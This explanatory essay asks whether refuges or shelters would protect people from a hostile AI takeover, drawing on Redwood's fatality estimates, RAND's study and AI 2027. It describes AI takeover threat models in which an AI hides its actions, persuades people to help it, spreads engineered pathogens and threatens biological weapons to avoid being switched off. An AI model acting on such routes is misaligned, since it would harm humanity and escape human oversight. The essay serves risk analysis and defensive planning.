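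A hostile AI's ability to adapt affects which of Hanson's two cutoffs applies. The soft cutoff assumes that a disaster has a single strength, but an AI that wanted everybody dead could observe who had survived its first attack, work out what was protecting them, and try something else. Differences between people would then delay extinction without preventing it, and the disaster would behave as if it had a hard cutoff, for which Hanson recommended prevention. He worked out the cutoffs for disasters such as wars, so applying them to AI is an inference from his argument. This inference assumes that the AI has both a reason to continue and the means to do so, and people who study AI disagree about both.

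### The people an AI would ignore

An AI might have no reason to hunt for a hundred people in a mine. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament who thought the difficulty of killing nearly everybody was perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and an AI could leave them alone, at least until they started to rebuild a civilisation that might threaten it.

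AISafety.info, a group of specialists and volunteers who explain AI risk, argues that people in a refuge would still have to live with the side effects of whatever the AI did. An AI in full control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, doubling it much faster than human economies have doubled. This growth would be limited by the matter and energy in the solar system, whereas a nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic meets immune systems. The AI might cover the land with power plants and data centres, capture the sunlight, or take the planet apart for materials, which could kill people even if the AI did not dislike them.

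Waste heat alone could change conditions quickly. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, the planet would warm by roughly 48°C, on the simplest model. That would take 6,000 times today's energy use, or between 12 and 13 doublings. Industry would reach that level in almost 300 years if it grew at 3 per cent a year, but in only about 13 years if it doubled every year. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they would take up land that people need for food. People who waited ten years in a refuge would therefore come out to worse conditions than when they went in, whereas after a nuclear winter they would come out to better ones.

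The argument assumes that the AI would not make even a small sacrifice to spare people. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post, gives one reason an AI might not make that sacrifice, which is that it could burn living things for energy and use that energy to work faster. The post estimates from memory that burning the living things on a square metre would release about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. If that is right, the AI would gain only about ten days of sunlight, and it would have to care a great deal about ten days to kill everybody for them.

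*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what would happen if AIs that went badly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. It estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Very slight concern for people might therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them. That concern could come from the AIs' training, or from a bargain with other beings that cared about humans, such as aliens the AIs expected to meet.

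Redwood put the chance of at least slight concern at about 85 per cent. It estimated a 20 per cent chance that slight concern would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get round to such a minor priority. Together these give a chance of about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern exists and is enough. After some adjustments, Redwood estimated that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people in about a quarter of takeovers. The next table gives Redwood's estimates of the chance of extinction within 300 years. The last column is an inference from the cause of death.

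| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover | Could a refuge help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | Hardly, since the damage would continue |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | Hardly, since it would search |
| Killing people helps the AI gain or keep power | 5% | Perhaps, if it stopped once it felt secure |

Redwood rounded the total to about 25 per cent and expected a takeover to kill about half of all people on average. The third cause accounts for only about a fifth of the extinctions, so on these figures a refuge could help in only a small share of cases. The post calls the topic very speculative and the notes low-effort, and the figures depend heavily on the 85 per cent chance of at least slight concern. One commenter put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With the rest of the reasoning unchanged,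 industrial expansion would then kill most people in about nine takeovers out of ten. Both estimates of that chance are guesses about the preferences of systems that nobody has built yet.

An AI that cared slightly about people might also provide a refuge itself. Redwood pointed out that an AI might boil the oceans but keep some people alive in a shelter. They would survive only as long as the AI maintained the shelter, so nothing they had built or stored beforehand would matter much.

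### What an AI would need to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. The lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, worked with an engineer and a mathematician and described the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They considered three methods an AI might use.

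They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, and an AI that launched all of them could not target everybody directly. Even if it aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Some people would survive and might rebuild. This agrees with Beckstead's reasons for thinking that a refuge would rarely be decisive after a nuclear war.

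Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill all but one person in two million to leave only 4,000. The team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them by other means. A refuge is a community that has isolated itself in advance, so it would add the most protection against pathogens.

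The third method was to heat the planet. The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. An AI that secretly had enough of them made could make the whole planet uninhabitable. A refuge would then have to feed its residents for centuries, which no proposal comes close to doing. The best protection would be to detect the production, since a large chemical industry is difficult to hide.

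Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons launches or chemical factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
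4. It would have to keep working without people to support it, because it would need to act again after society had started to collapse.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four capabilities would fail. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that RAND thought AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could still do great damage if people programmed it to, connected it to critical systems and let it make decisions. Vermeer also thought somebody might plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

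Critics of the study replied that an AI need not kill everybody in a single campaign. It could first take control, which might require very few deaths. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one inhabitant in 8,000. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The critics also asked why a more capable system would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. One reader answered that even a very capable AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should give an example of a method that would work.

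In the Netherlands, thousands of people hid from the occupiers and survived until armies from outside defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to defeat it, and people in a refuge could only wait for it to fail or change its behaviour.

The RAND team and its critics disagree less than they seem to. The team's fourth capability, operating without human workers, allows for a second round of attacks, so isolated communities that would hinder a pandemic might only delay an AI that has all four capabilities. The patient AI that the critics describe needs the same capability, because it could hardly wait for centuries if it depended on people to keep its machines running. Whether a refuge is useless therefore depends largely on whether the AI can do without human workers.

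The evidence from current systems is stronger for some of these capabilities than for others. Vermeer noted that developers are trying to build more autonomous AI and have observed systems capable of scheming and deception, which is relevant to the third capability. Richard Moulange, an AI policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argues that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology and that the field has invested too little in defensive technology. His argument applies mostly to people who would use AI as a tool.

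The length of task that AI systems can finish by themselves has also grown quickly. In 2025 it was often said to double about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from the research organisation METR, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These measurements cover tasks done on a computer, so they provide very little evidence about whether AI systems could mine ore, make chips and repair power lines without people.

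### Would Mars be far enough away?

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, at Musk's rocket factory after the two had met at a conference in 2012. Musk said one reason he wanted to settle Mars was that a colony might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on its work.

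In the New York Times's version, which Gizmodo repeated, Hassabis said the colony would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. In Isaacson's version, by contrast, AI is one more danger that people might escape by going to Mars.

Distance is a greater obstacle for people than for an AI. A crew travelling to Mars needs air, food, water and protection from radiation for many months. A machine needs none of these except perhaps some shielding, and software can travel by radio, which takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. A young colony would depend on computers for its air and power and would probably get its software updates from Earth, so an AI that had taken over on Earth might reach the colony's life support long before any spacecraft arrived. The colonists could cut the link, but they would have to do so before they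 accepted anything harmful, and then manage without supplies from Earth.

Musk did not drop the idea. In 2023 he told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing" and speculated about how long people had to build a self-sustaining colony before an AI disaster. The investor Peter Thiel has since claimed that Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project in 2024, but UnHerd (2025) noted that Musk had called a colony essential to the long-term survival of civilisation only a month before Thiel's remarks appeared.

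A colony could still help in the case Musk first described, a disaster confined to Earth, including a war or pandemic that people started with the help of AI. It might also outlast an AI that destroyed itself along with everybody on Earth. In both cases the colony would have to survive without imports, so it would be much larger and more expensive than Jebari's eighty people on the Moon.

### An AI that fails partway

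Beckstead's sentence assumes that the AI can keep operating until everyone is dead. An AI with the first three of RAND's capabilities but not the fourth could spread a pathogen that killed almost everybody, then stop working within months because nobody was left to run the power stations. The danger would fade, no machine would look for survivors, and the Earth would remain habitable. People in a refuge would be in the same position as in any other engineered pandemic, though they might be the only people left.

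An AI that understood that it depended on people would have a strong reason not to do this, but a mistaken or desperate one might. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, mentioned the possibility that an AI would gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilding. It would not have to kill everyone at the first attempt, because it could attack again later. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI restored its industry before the survivors recovered enough to stop it. A hundred people in hiding could do little to stop it, but the scattered communities that RAND described could do more. A refuge would matter if those communities had died and the AI then failed to rebuild.

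Several AIs might also try to take power and fail. Redwood noted that failed attempts could kill many people, and that this is more likely when there are many uncontrolled AIs, since one of them may benefit from mass deaths. Other AIs or governments might then defeat the attacker, in which case refuges would be about as valuable as they are in a war or a pandemic.

Even with a small chance of protecting people from a hostile AI, a refuge could be as useful against AI as in its main use, against engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median chances of extinction by 2100 were 0.38 per cent from AI and 0.01 per cent from engineered pathogens. A refuge that halved the pathogen risk would remove 0.005 percentage points. It would reduce the AI risk by the same amount if it prevented one in 76 of the extinctions that AI would otherwise cause. If it could help only in the fifth of cases where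 the AI killed people to gain or keep power, it would have to succeed in about one in 15 of those. The superforecasters who best predicted others' answers gave a lower AI forecast of 0.088 per cent, which would raise the one in 76 to about one in 18.

So even a low success rate may matter a lot against a hostile AI, the danger refuges protect against least well. The comparison is weak because both forecasts are very uncertain. It also gives no reason to think that a success rate of one in 76 is achievable, and a refuge built against disease might do nothing against an AI that searched for it.

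### Power without killing

An AI might take control and leave most people alive. Redwood thought that about three in four takeovers would not end in extinction, although many of those would still kill large numbers of people. In a takeover with few deaths, the species would survive without a refuge. But people would no longer decide their own future, and a hidden community could not give that power back to everyone else.

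A refuge might preserve a small group that the AI did not govern, but only if the AI did not find it or did not mind it. Redwood suggested that an AI without complete control might kill people because they still posed a slight threat, and a secret, defended shelter could look like such a threat. An openly harmless community, such as a fishing village, might be safer than armed people in a mine. This is a guess about how an AI would judge threats, and it conflicts with the usual advice to hide and defend refuges.

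### Denying an AI an easy victory

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is the best-known recent story about a hostile AI, and in one of its two endings the AI kills even people in shelters. The AI, called Consensus-1, spends about three months filling prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, then decides in mid-2030 that people are in the way. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons that cause no symptoms until it triggers them, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the few who are left, including people in private bunkers and sailors on submarines. The scenario is presented as one of many possible futures, so it illustrates Beckstead's sentence without adding evidence for it.

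Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that it gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences much as they are. In a world where AI has already cured ageing, he argued, the second-strongest AI could at least fit sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He estimated that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate alerts to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger general immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

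Buterin thought that cutting transmission by a factor of 10 to 20 would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Cutting that by a factor of 18 would bring it to one or below, and the outbreak would shrink, but a factor of 10 would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would still spread. For measles, his claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, although he expected technology to do much better than these figures. A designed pathogen could also be more infectious than measles.

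He argued that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position, not that people would win. Suppose complete control is worth 100 to the AI, its present position is worth 60, and a failed attack leaves it with nothing. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. An AI that expected people to shut it down next week might value its present position at only 5, and would attack at any chance above 5 per cent. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that values its present position highly, and poorly on the desperate kind that Snyder-Beattie described.

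Snyder-Beattie used the term "deterrence by denial" for a similar idea in his 80,000 Hours interview. An attacker has less reason to use a weapon if defences make it unlikely to work. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that diseases do not affect an AI, and that merely threatening to use one could give it a strong bargaining position against people who wanted to switch it off. Protection against disease weakens both the threat and the attack itself.

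The equipment he recommended is cheap and simple. A reusable rubber respirator filters out about 99 per cent of particles, keeps for about twenty years in storage, and can go six months without new filters. Snyder-Beattie estimated that protecting all of Norway would cost about $50 million, or $9 a person, whereas a converted submarine costs about $5 million for each person aboard. He saw such measures as a way to buy time until better countermeasures were ready. *The four pillars*, the written version of his programme's plan, favours general defences because a creative adversary has too many ways to get around a vaccine or drug designed for a known threat. That reasoning is stronger if the adversary is an AI.

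These arguments support protecting millions of people much more strongly than they support Hanson's refuge. A hundred people hidden in a mine would not make an AI's attack more likely to fail, because they could not stop it from taking over everything else. Millions of people who stayed healthy could keep running the power grid, the army and the laboratories, and fight back.

Buterin argued that even widespread defences would fail unless three conditions were met. The hostile AI must not control all the local bodies that run physical security, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thought people could influence all three, for example by giving officials their own AI systems to check what they are told. Respirators and air filters do not protect against an AI that gains power by persuading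 the people who run the police.
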